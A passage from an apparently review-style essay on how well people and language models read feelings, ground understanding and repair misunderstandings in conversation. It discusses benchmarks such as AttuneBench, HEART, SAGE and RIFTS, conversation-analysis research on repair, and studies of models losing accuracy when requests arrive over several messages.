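| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.106 | 0.257 | 0.859 | 0.817 | 0.450 | 0.691 |

### Naming the feeling

The exact-match score is F1, which falls when a model misses emotions or names wrong ones. It is twice the number of matches, divided by the number of emotions the participant chose plus the number the model chose. If a participant tags a turn as "upset" and "nervous", and a model guesses "upset", "scared" and "irritable", there is one match and five choices in total, so F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

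Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141. The choice of model accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in these scores, so exact matching is almost no help in identifying which model reads feelings best.

Exact matching is also strict. The list contains both "scared" and "afraid", and a model that picks the wrong one gets no credit. The list has no word for sad, lonely, happy or relieved, so somebody who misses a dead parent has to choose a word like "upset" or "distressed". Lubrano and colleagues therefore calculated a second score that gives partial credit to words that are close in pleasantness and intensity. This raised the models' scores to between 0.227 and 0.278, which is still low. Part of the reason may be that tagging was optional. If a participant felt uneasy but didn't tag the feeling, a model that guessed "nervous" would be marked wrong.

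People find the task hard too. In a small pilot, three people did the same task for seven of the conversations, and their exact-match scores were between 0.168 and 0.192. The best model scored 0.141, but the comparison is rough because the models were scored on all 200 conversations. Ickes's percentages are on a different scale, but both sets of results suggest that onlookers miss most of what a person reports feeling.

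The three onlookers seem to have agreed with one another more than with the participants. On average, two onlookers shared 22.5% of the emotions that either of them chose, which is higher than their F1 scores against the participants' own tags. Their agreement measured by F1 would be at least as high, because F1 is the less strict measure. Seven conversations are too few to prove much, but the result illustrates the problem with answer keys based on consensus, which may reflect what onlookers agree on rather than what participants reported feeling.

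Models were also worse at tracking the feelings of participants who reported a mental health diagnosis. With partial credit, the average score was 0.202 for these participants and 0.310 for the others, and all eleven models scored lower for the first group. This would be important if it held generally, but the two groups had only five and six people. Three participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so how one or two people used the tags could greatly affect the averages.

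### Knowing what reply the person wants

A person can recognise that a friend is upset without knowing whether the friend wants advice. On the yes-or-no questions, every model was better at identifying what the chatbot's reply had done (83% to 86% correct) than what the participant would have wanted it to do (77% to 83%). This makes sense because a reader can see whether a reply contains a question but has to infer whether the person wanted to be asked one.

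The three people in the pilot got 74% to 81% of the participants' wishes right, and the models averaged 80% on the same conversations, so the models did about as well as people. But some of the questions are easy. Most people presumably want a reply to match the seriousness of their situation, and a model can guess that without knowing anything about the person.

Choosing between whole replies separated the models much more clearly. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted the participant's preference in 64.6% of comparisons, and Qwen 2.5 72B in 45%. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of the three replies with the participant's, using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.34. Five models had negative averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030) did about as well as guessing, while GPT-5.4, Qwen and Grok 4 scored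 between −0.125 and −0.135, a weak tendency to favour the replies that participants liked less.

This tendency is hard to interpret because the participant had written one of the three replies. People probably like a reply they have just written to suit themselves. A model could therefore do well by spotting the human-written reply, and one that favors polished chatbot prose could do badly without misunderstanding anyone's feelings. In one of the paper's charts, the participant's reply even counts as the best by definition, the chatbot's revised reply as second best and its first reply as the worst. The models ranked in much the same order whichever chatbot the participant had talked to, so the result doesn't depend on one chatbot's style. But every set of replies included one by the participant, so a score based only on the two chatbot replies would better test whether a model can identify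 what people want.

The people in the pilot saw the same three replies and predicted 50%, 63% and 72% of the preferences. Their average of 62% was higher than the models' 54% on the same conversations, but pairs of them agreed only 58% of the time on average. One of them had been the participant in one of the seven conversations and, weeks later, correctly predicted 60% of their own preferences and about 80% of their own yes-or-no answers. This is a single conversation, but it suggests that nobody could get close to 100%, and that 65% is a better score than it looks.

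The two Claude Opus models were the best at predicting which reply a participant would prefer and the worst at saying what the participant wanted from a reply. This resembles the distinction Cantor and Kihlstrom drew between knowledge people can state and knowledge they show in action. A model might pick out a good reply without being able to list what makes it good. But the contrast is modest, because the Opus models trailed the leader by only about six points on the yes-or-no questions.

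After each conversation, participants said what they had mostly been looking for, such as someone to listen or help with a decision. GPT-5.4, by contrast, was the best model at guessing these goals, with an average overlap of 0.71 with the participants' answers, but it ranked the replies slightly against their preferences. A model can correctly guess that someone wants to vent and still misjudge which of three sympathetic replies they would like best. The people in the pilot scored only 0.07 to 0.19 at guessing these goals, possibly because they ticked too few of the options.

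Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in models consists of separate abilities. Across all models and conversations, exact emotion matching correlated at only .03 with predicting the preferred reply and .00 with knowing what the person wanted. The latter two correlated at −.10 with each other. As with the theory-of-mind tests, unreliable scores could hide stronger relationships. Exact matching scores barely differ between models, and even people can't predict preferences consistently, so the correlations would be low however closely the underlying abilities were related. The results are convincing evidence that one of these scores can't replace another, but weaker evidence that the abilities themselves are separate.

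This also makes the benchmark's overall score hard to interpret. Emotions count for 24% of the score, the yes-or-no questions and preferences for 49%, and guesses about the conversation as a whole for 27%. All eleven models score between 50.1 and 54.3 out of 100. Opus 4.6 ranks first even though it was second to last at identifying what participants wanted, and different weights could easily change the order.

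### Writing the reply

A model that knows what someone needs still has to put it into words. *AttuneBench* measures this skill only indirectly. Mistral Large, one of the eleven models, rated the models' replies, which the participants never read. These ratings correlated only weakly with the other scores, at .23 or below. It is unclear how far an AI judge can be trusted to rate such replies.

*HEART* (2026) directly compares people and models. It uses 300 unfinished conversations between somebody with a problem and a supporter, most of them from an existing collection in which paid volunteers had played both roles. For each conversation, three people and 16 models each wrote the supporter's next message in one to three sentences. The human writers came from a pool of 12 that included clinicians. Human raters then compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them.

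The raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of the comparisons between a model and a person and the person's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the models, some of them fairly weak, won 57% of the time. GPT-5 ranked first overall, and eight of the 16 models ranked above the human entry. The messages that supporters had written in the original conversations ranked last. Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model, Polaris 4.0, ranked second, which is a possible conflict of interest.

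People used a wider range of approaches than models did. The researchers labelled each reply with whichever of 15 strategies it used, such as validating a feeling or offering another way to see the situation. The gap in use between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the four main families of models. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The set-up may explain some of this difference, because the researchers told the models to acknowledge feelings and the human figures combine the styles of 12 writers.

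Warmth was less effective with people who rejected it. In 20 of the conversations, the researchers used a language model to make the person seeking help angry or mistrustful. Human writers more often named the tension openly or set a limit, while models tended to go on reassuring and suggesting solutions. The leading models lost their advantage in these conversations and did about as well as people. Twenty conversations are too few to establish how large the difference is, but they suggest that models are best at the kind of support that suits most people and have more trouble when someone needs something else.

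Scores on *HEART* correlated at .70 with an index of general ability in knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding. This is as high as the strongest correlations between the George Washington test and verbal intelligence. But o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same general score and finished far apart on *HEART*, so general ability does not fully determine how supportive a model sounds.

The raters in this study judged replies meant for somebody else, so they could say which sounded more supportive but not which would have helped the person who had the problem. The researchers acknowledge this and call what they measured perceived empathy. Writing one good message is also much easier than keeping a conversation going for half an hour, when the other person may react badly to something the model has said.

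### Answering over a whole conversation

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests longer exchanges by having a language model play the person in distress. The method, SAGE, gives this simulated person a personality, a detailed problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. One simulated person might only want to vent, while another might want help with a moral dilemma without being judged. After each message from the tested model, the simulating model infers how the person would feel, updates a numerical mood score, and writes the person's next message to fit that mood. The tested model's result is the mood score at the end of the conversation.

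SAGE therefore combines all the abilities that *AttuneBench* tries to measure separately. A model has to recognize the feeling, work out what the person wants without being told, and write a suitable reply. A low score does not show which of these steps failed. If the model gives practical advice to someone who wants to vent, the person's mood falls, and the model can notice this from their next message and change course.

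The researchers tested 18 models from 2024 and early 2025 in 100 conversations each. The average final score was 79.9 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 31.8 for the August 2024 version, and 19.1 for Qwen 2.5 72B. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same average, about 54, but DeepSeek-R1 was less consistent, with more conversations ending at the very top of the scale (31 against 19) and more ending near the bottom (28 against 24).

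These scores are useful only if the simulated moods resemble those of real people. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of .82 between the mood scores and ratings on a questionnaire used to assess relationships in counselling. But the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the distressed person and filled in the questionnaire, so the two measures were bound to have a lot in common.

They also asked four people to read 100 points in the conversations and say whether the person's mood should rise or fall. SAGE agreed with them 85% of the time on average, slightly more than they agreed with one another (78.5%). This shows that the simulated reactions are plausible to onlookers. But judging whether a mood should rise or fall is much easier than answering the questions in Ickes's studies, and his standard also requires comparing those judgments with the person's own account of their feelings. The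 onlookers in *AttuneBench* could agree about a participant's feelings and still be wrong, which the researchers could discover only because the participant had reported them. A simulated person has no feelings to report, so this check isn't possible. A rising mood score also doesn't show whether the conversation did the person any good.

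## How do conversations break down, and how do people repair them?

Eyal and colleagues found that asking a partner about their opinions works better than imagining their perspective. People also check their understanding throughout ordinary conversations, usually with a word or two, such as "Who?" or "This Friday?" Researchers can count these checks to measure how often understanding fails, but the count includes only failures that someone noticed.

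### Common ground

Conversation depends on common ground, which is what the parties know and know they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" for the work people do to establish that a listener has understood a speaker. In a recorded exchange they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers "no". They argue that Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara had checked it. On their account, the speaker presents some words, and the listener then accepts them by giving evidence of having understood.

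A listener who says "uh huh" or keeps looking at the speaker is paying attention and seems to follow, but a proper reply is better evidence of understanding because it can reveal a mistake. In a Marx Brothers joke that Clark and Brennan quote, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he says he doesn't know because he's very ticklish. If he had only nodded, she would have thought he understood.

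People in conversation try to reach "a criterion sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfect understanding, and that criterion is stricter when a mistake would matter more. Clark and Schaefer found in 1987 that people who called British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. Few people would repeat gossip back word for word, but one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless. By the same reasoning, an agent should check more carefully before it buys a plane ticket than before it suggests a film.

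How people check understanding also depends on the effort involved. Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of effort, including forming a sentence, producing it, changing speakers and correcting a mistake. Speech is quick, and a listener can murmur "okay" without interrupting. Typing is slower, a typed "okay" is hard to time, and changing speakers takes more work, so people try to do more in each turn. Text also lets readers go back to a message, and email lets the writer revise it before sending. Clark and Brennan expect people to choose whatever takes the least effort for both parties together.

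Chatbots change this balance because a model can write in seconds a page that takes its user minutes to read. When a request is unclear, a short question from the model may save the user a lot of effort.

### Who starts a repair and who completes it

Repair is how speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses this word instead of "correction" because people often repair things that aren't wrong. A speaker who stops to search for a name, for instance, has made no error. People also let errors pass. In one recording, an Avon saleswoman calls a perfume "the newest fragrances", and the customer just says "uh huh".

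The person who starts a repair is not always the one who completes it. The table gives an example from the recordings of each combination.

| | The speaker completes it | The other person completes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker starts it** | A woman says "this year", then "I mean this quarter". | A man can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan". |
| **The other person starts it** | Dan says that Al is here. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan says "Well he was." | One person says "playing around", and the other changes it to "fooling around". |

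Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference, meaning a feature of how conversation works rather than what anyone wants. Speakers get the first chance to fix a problem because they can do so before they finish their turn. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and they often wait slightly longer than usual before replying, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it.

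Listeners tend to point to a problem and leave the speaker to fix it. In a game of tag, a boy called Steven counted "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan let him finish and then asked "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?", although she presumably knew which number he had missed. Steven repeated his mistake, but got it right after another child asked "Eleven?"

### Three ways for a listener to start

Suppose Nadia asks her flatmate Leo to give the spare keys to Alex on Friday. If Leo doesn't fully understand, he can start a repair in three ways:

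- **Open request:** Leo says "Sorry?" Nadia can't tell which part he missed, so she repeats the whole sentence.
- **Restricted request:** Leo asks "To who?" This shows that he caught the rest, and Nadia only has to say "Alex".
- **Offered interpretation:** Leo asks "Alex from downstairs?" Nadia can say yes, or tell him that she meant her cousin Alex.

Leo shows which Alex he has in mind only when he offers an interpretation. If he had asked "To who?" and heard "Alex" again, he might still have given the keys to the wrong person.

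These three types accounted for an average of 92% of the repairs that listeners started in a study of 12 languages from eight language families. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) filmed informal conversations between families and friends for *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, in languages including English, Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners started 2,053 repairs, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Repair as a whole must be more frequent, because this figure leaves out speakers who correct themselves unprompted.

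An open request such as "Sorry?" is easiest for the listener but leaves most of the work to the speaker. In all 12 languages, listeners tended to make their requests as specific as they could. The estimated chance of an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions and 76% to 78% when there was noise, people talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else. When a first request failed, listeners usually made the next one more specific. On average, the request and its answer together were about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

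A chatbot that prompted a repair every 1.4 minutes would not necessarily be doing as well as a person. The people in these films were often eating or cooking while they talked, and many of their repairs dealt with mishearing. Typed conversations don't have that problem, but they have typing errors and lack tone of voice, so they need their own baseline repair rate.

### The tangram task

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people build common ground when they start with almost none. They gave both students in each of eight pairs the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, abstract silhouettes made of seven simple shapes. A screen separated the partners. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put the matching set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, whereas the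 director in Keysar and colleagues' experiments followed a script. Each pair played six rounds with the same figures in different orders.

One director first described a figure as a person who's ice skating, "except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director called it just "the ice skater". Descriptions also got shorter on average.

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
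| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures for which the matcher sought more description | 36% | 3% |

The fall in words measures growing common ground, because "the ice skater" is clear only to someone who remembers the longer description. The fall doesn't seem to be fully explained by directors needing fewer words as fewer cards were left to choose from in each round. Descriptions shortened by an average of 4.6 words from one card to the next in the first round but by only 0.4 in the sixth, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way in both.

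Krauss and Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if their listeners could answer. This suggests that the partners worked out the shorter names together, rather than directors becoming more concise through practice alone.

### Counting breakdowns

To count repairs, researchers need to agree on what a repair is. Dingemanse and colleagues developed their coding rules together, tested all the coders on the same English recordings, and analysed only the features that were coded consistently. This makes their count of repairs reliable, but it doesn't measure how many misunderstandings occurred.

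A repair happens only when someone notices trouble and tries to deal with it, so fewer repairs can mean either that people understood each other well or that someone was confused and kept quiet. In the tangram task, the fall in requests for more description is reasonably read as a sign of better understanding, because the matchers misplaced only 2% of the figures. If they had misplaced many, the same fall would suggest that they had stopped checking.

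Task errors are therefore a useful second measure, since a misplaced card shows a failure whether or not anyone noticed it. But most conversations have no known correct outcome to check against. Counting errors can also miss a misunderstanding, because a matcher who didn't follow the last description could still place the last card correctly by elimination.

After any kind of conversation, researchers can ask people to rate how well they understood each other. These ratings are accurate only if people know when they have misunderstood, and they often don't. In Eyal and colleagues' experiment with couples, for instance, people greatly overestimated how many of their partner's answers they had predicted correctly.

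Onlookers can provide ratings too. Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2016), in *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, describe a contest that first took place in 2015. Its organisers collected typed conversations between people and a Japanese chat program, then had onlookers imagine themselves in the user's place and give each of the program's messages one of three labels:

1. Not a breakdown: it is easy to continue the conversation.
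2. Possible breakdown: it is difficult to continue smoothly.
3. Breakdown: it is difficult to continue.

In one conversation, the program said that it was nice to go shopping alone and, two messages later, that it was fun to go with someone. The contestants' software had to predict how observers would label such messages.

Thirty people labelled each message in the test set, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to only 0.27 when the organisers combined the second and third labels. The organisers therefore asked contestants to predict how the votes would divide as well as which label would get the most. This seems sensible, since the division of votes distinguishes a message that half the onlookers find confusing from one that nobody does.

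Researchers now use later editions to test language models. In *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025) combined the two breakdown labels and compared models' judgments with those of most annotators on English data from the fifth edition. GPT-4o agreed with them between 81.4% and 83.5% of the time on the full set, depending on the prompt, while the best earlier program had scored 77.9%. But in *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) tested GPT-4o with two prompts on English data from the same edition, and it scored only 65.2% and 66.9%. About 66% of the messages counted as breakdowns, by calculation from their figures, so a program that always answered "breakdown" would have done about as well. The two teams describe almost the same rule for turning votes into labels, and it isn't clear why their results differ so much.

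Identifying what went wrong is even harder. Mayr and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose from a list of error types, such as contradicting an earlier message or ignoring a question. For breakdowns in Japanese, it chose exactly the same types as the annotators only 18.8% of the time.

The challenge's labels also don't measure misunderstanding. A program that contradicts itself about shopping may still have understood the user. And if Leo had been a chatbot and offered to take the keys downstairs, an onlooker who didn't know about the cousin would have found the conversation easy to continue.

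Some researchers identify breakdowns by how a conversation ends rather than by onlookers' opinions. Ghassel and colleagues also used BETOLD, a collection of 13,524 service calls. A call counts as a breakdown if the caller hung up late in the call or was transferred to a human agent, which happened in about a third of the calls. This measure is more objective, but people sometimes hang up for reasons unrelated to the conversation, and a call that ends with a booking for the wrong day counts as a success if the caller doesn't notice the mistake.

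### Breakdowns that nobody notices

If Leo had thought of Alex from downstairs and said "Sure", the conversation would have contained no repair, and both flatmates would have rated it as clear. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that a listener who lets the conversation go on signals understanding, but may have misunderstood without realising it or may be pretending to understand.

Sometimes the listener's reply reveals the mistake to the speaker. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' recordings, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open. The other person points and says "Most of 'em", and Annie explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. The listener hadn't noticed the misunderstanding, but Annie could tell from the answer. A reply of "Sure" would not have revealed it. Replies that restate a request, or show how the listener intends to carry it out, therefore give speakers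 a better chance of catching misunderstandings.

To detect a misunderstanding that neither person notices, a researcher needs information that neither of them has. In the MapTask recordings, one person describes a route on a map, and the other tries to draw it on a second map that differs from the first. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) presents a scheme for labelling misunderstandings in these conversations. Suppose that each map shows one bridge, but in a different place. The first person says to go past the bridge, the second does so, and both are satisfied. A researcher who can see both maps knows that they mean different bridges. To find such cases, the researcher has to record what "the bridge" refers to for each person separately.

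The same paper describes a finding by Bard and colleagues that may help explain such misunderstandings. Speakers in MapTask pronounced a landmark's name less clearly the second time they mentioned it, even when the listener hadn't heard the first mention. They seemed to go by what was familiar to themselves, much as adults who know where the violin is let that knowledge affect their predictions about Vicki.

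Outside the laboratory, researchers usually don't have both maps, but they can question each person separately after the conversation, as Ickes did to compare what people felt with what their partners guessed. Nadia would write that the keys were for her cousin, and Leo that they were for the neighbour. The question has to be specific, because both would say yes if asked only whether they had agreed on who would get the keys.

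## Do language models notice misunderstanding and repair it?

Language models seldom check that they have understood a request. They usually fill in whatever is missing, answer at length, and leave the user to correct any mistakes. If an early guess is wrong, they often keep parts of it even after the user has supplied the correct information. Researchers have trained small models to do much better, so the cause seems to be more how developers train models than what models can do.

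### Fewer questions than people ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people at the same points in the same conversations. It used 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions for three kinds of grounding: clarifying what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question, and only acknowledging what they had said.

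In one lesson, a student said they were the leader of the class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated the student on having such a big responsibility.

The researchers calculated that GPT-3.5's turns were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain this kind of grounding. The gap depended on the setting. In emotional support, 28% of human turns contained a follow-up question, compared with 11% of the model's. In the English lessons, the two rates were nearly the same, at about 12%. Even people rarely asked for clarification, doing so in 3% of the supporters' turns and 4% of the teachers', so the model's near-zero rates mean only a few missing questions. Even one missing question can matter a great deal, though, if it would have revealed that someone was in danger.

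A model can also ask questions at the wrong moment. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, to compare when GPT-3.5 and human supporters asked follow-up questions in emotional support conversations. Kappa was 0.12. When the researchers instructed the model to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns, 1.5 times as often as the supporters, and kappa rose to 0.26.

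Shaikh and colleagues regard this as a poor result, but they measured a kappa of only 0.36 between people, so the instruction closed more than half of the gap in timing. It did not improve the timing of clarification, where agreement stayed at about chance.

### Who repairs conversations with chatbots

GPT-3.5 was writing single turns for other people's conversations, whereas Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied people talking to chatbots for their own purposes. They used English conversations from Bing Chat and from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, after the researchers had checked its labels against their own on 30 conversations.

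Users made most of the repairs. About 23% of their turns with chatbots corrected a misunderstanding or restated an earlier request, compared with 7% with a human assistant. Some users started over in a new conversation. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of conversations began with another attempt at something from the previous half hour.

The study's best-known finding is that chatbots are three times less likely than people to clarify. The people in this comparison were users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, while chatbots clarified in 2%. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the gap may reflect whether the speaker is asking for help or giving it more than whether the speaker is a person or a machine.

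Other contrasts are harder to explain this way. Users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. An assistant unsure what a question means can give a long answer that covers three readings instead of asking which one the user meant, but the user then has to find the right one.

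Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In WildChat, a user's first turn had a 12% chance of addressing a misunderstanding, but a turn that came right after one of these had a 30% chance. Shaikh and colleagues call this compounding. The figures don't show that one failure causes the next, because a request that is hard to explain or beyond the model's ability would also produce several repairs in a row.

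The researchers also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the opening message alone, what kind of grounding the user would go on to do, and kept the messages with the strongest predictions. For some messages, such as "I need to remove a heart", a chatbot should ask for more information. Others, such as a request to convert one data type to another in a programming language, need only an answer.

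Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded appropriately to 96% of the messages that needed no clarifying question but only 2% of those that did. Some of the items are debatable, though too few to explain a 2% success rate. For example, the benchmark expects a clarifying question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would be happy with a list of common causes. The prediction model was also only modestly better than chance at predicting what users would do, scoring 0.61 where chance is 0.5.

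Llama 3.1 8B improved to 54% when a version of the prediction model decided when to add an instruction to ask a question. The same method had produced the test, so the improvement probably looks larger than it would on other tests. But the result fits the earlier study, in which a general instruction to ask more questions mainly increased the number of questions.

### When a request arrives in pieces

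A model that doesn't ask clarifying questions may still do well if it changes its answer as the user explains more. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting ordinary test questions into several messages. In one question, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to build up a stock of 60. Eight melt every hour, for a net gain of 12, so the answer is five hours.

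In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting may give three hours. It then has to recognise that the new fact changes the answer.

The researchers took 600 questions and requests from six kinds of task, including Python programming, database queries and writing summaries, and split each into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user in more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. After a wrong answer, a model could try again until the user had no more facts to add. Even so, performance was 39% lower on average than when the whole request came in one message. Splitting a request into just two messages was enough to lower performance. When models received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so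 the change in wording explains little of the loss.

Each model attempted each task ten times so that the researchers could measure ability and consistency separately. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubled, so the models could often still solve the problem but did so much less consistently.

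Laban and colleagues found several likely reasons. Models attempted a full answer too early, relied too heavily on their own wrong answers, and gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. They also wrote long replies full of assumptions, which they could later confuse with things the user had said. Replies from the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were a third longer, which may be why these models did no better than the others.

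The simulated user always supplied every necessary fact and seldom did anything unexpected, so the researchers suspect that real conversations go worse. But the simulated user also didn't object to mistakes. A person who heard "three hours" and knew about the melting would probably say it was wrong, which would give the model a much clearer reason to start again.

Newer models have improved only a little. Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found bigger losses on four of the six tasks in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), even though they had put the pieces of each request into a logical order. The table shows the success rates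 of the two newer models they tested.

| Task | GPT-5.2, one message | GPT-5.2, several messages | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, one message | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 83.2% | 39.4% | 98.3% | 78.4% |
| Database queries | 96.3% | 49.4% | 94.4% | 43.6% |
| Commands to other software | 90.2% | 35.6% | 92.2% | 42.3% |
| Maths problems | 94.5% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 78.8% |

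The losses on database queries and software commands are the most worrying for agents, because agents do much of their work by sending them. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agents of late 2026 may have smaller losses.

### Why models answer too soon

One reason is that developers often train models on single replies. In preference training, a person or another model compares two replies to the same message, and the developers adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. The comparison leaves out the next turn, where the benefit of a good question would appear, so a complete answer tends to look more helpful.

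Shaikh and colleagues found signs of this in UltraFeedback, a public collection of such comparisons, where questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested it repeatedly during training. Training on example conversations made no clear difference to how well its grounding matched people's in emotional support, but the match got worse as preference training went on. The model acknowledged and clarified slightly more often after preference training than before, so it had become worse at choosing when to do so, not less likely to do it.

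Liu and colleagues argue that guessing is a rational response to this kind of training, because a model given an incomplete request does best on average by assuming what a typical user would want. This is often good for the user too. Someone who asks for a poem may find it easier to say what to change in a first attempt than to answer five questions beforehand. Clark and Brennan's reasoning implies that guessing becomes a poor strategy when mistakes are expensive, as with a plane ticket, or when the model can't revise its guess.

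The researchers also argue that better training alone can't solve the problem, because the user's messages leave out information that no model can recover. That is true early in a conversation, but by the last message of these tests the user has supplied everything, and the same model can solve the task when it gets the same facts in a list.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, showed that training can close most of the gap. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. First, the models learned from examples to hold back an answer or ask a question while information was missing, but this made them hold back too often. In the second stage, one copy of each model received all the facts in a single list, while another went through the conversation message by message. Training adjusted the second copy to match the probabilities that the first gave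 to each next word of the final answer.

After training, the models' scores on maths problems given over several messages were 92% to 100% of their original scores with the single list. This closed 75% to 100% of the gap between the two formats. For example, a model that originally scored 90% with the list and 60% over several messages would close 80% of the gap by reaching 84%. With only a little more training, the models made up most of their losses on database queries and software commands.

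These results show that small models can learn to use information that arrives late. They are weaker evidence about when a model should stop waiting, because in this test the conversation was incomplete until the last message. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark that labels every turn by whether the user has said enough for an answer. In 21% of its conversations, the user gives all the needed information early, so a model can't succeed just by waiting for the end.

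Even the people who built this benchmark had trouble deciding what counted as enough. Eight annotators checked the first version and found that it treated some unnecessary details as essential, including some that only confirmed what anyone would assume. After corrections and removals, 423 of the original 504 conversations remained.

### Recognising a robot's mistakes

Asking a question prevents misunderstanding, but a model also has to notice when a conversation has already gone wrong. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this when they watch a robot talk with people. The researchers collected 403 videos of conversations with Jibo, a small tabletop robot that can turn its head and body but has no arms. In some, Jibo exchanged personal stories with people, using ChatGPT to produce its replies. In others,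 it followed a script as a wellbeing coach in student rooms and private homes.

Three trained research assistants marked moments when the robot behaved well or made a social error, and explained why. The errors included replying too late and forgetting a user's name. When more than one assistant labelled the same moment, they agreed 91% of the time. The researchers then gave 18 models, or versions of models, transcripts of the marked moments, in most cases with still pictures or video.

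| Task | Best model | Person | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the robot made an error | 55% | 77% | 50% |
| Choose the reason for an error | 55% | 63% | 20% |
| Choose what the robot should have done | 48% | 54% | 20% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash was the best model at detecting errors, but it did little better than guessing. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 40% of the time. GPT-4o, with a few worked examples in its prompt, was the best model on the other two tasks, in which the models were told that the robot had made an error. It came close to the human score on both.

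This suggests that noticing an error is harder for models than explaining one. A chatbot that apologises sensibly when a user complains may still miss the problem when nobody complains. But the comparison isn't quite fair. The wrong options in the last two tasks came from other conversations, so a model could sometimes rule them out because they didn't suit the topic.

The models also received less information than the research assistants had when they first marked the videos. Many models got 15 still images, which can hardly show a short pause or an interruption, and the largest group of labels concerned timing. The person in the table worked with the same short segments and questions as the models. These errors would partly disappear in a typed conversation, and judging someone else's conversation may be harder or easier than noticing trouble in one's own.

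### Talking to someone who is hard to understand

In *Social Veil*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models take part in conversations with a difficult partner. Their test, SocialVeil, uses role-play scenarios from an earlier benchmark, SOTOPIA, in which two agents each have a private goal. The researchers removed hints about these goals from the scene descriptions, so the agents had to learn each other's goals through conversation.

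An episode consists of seven things:

E = (A₁, A₂, g₁, g₂, p₁, p₂, b)

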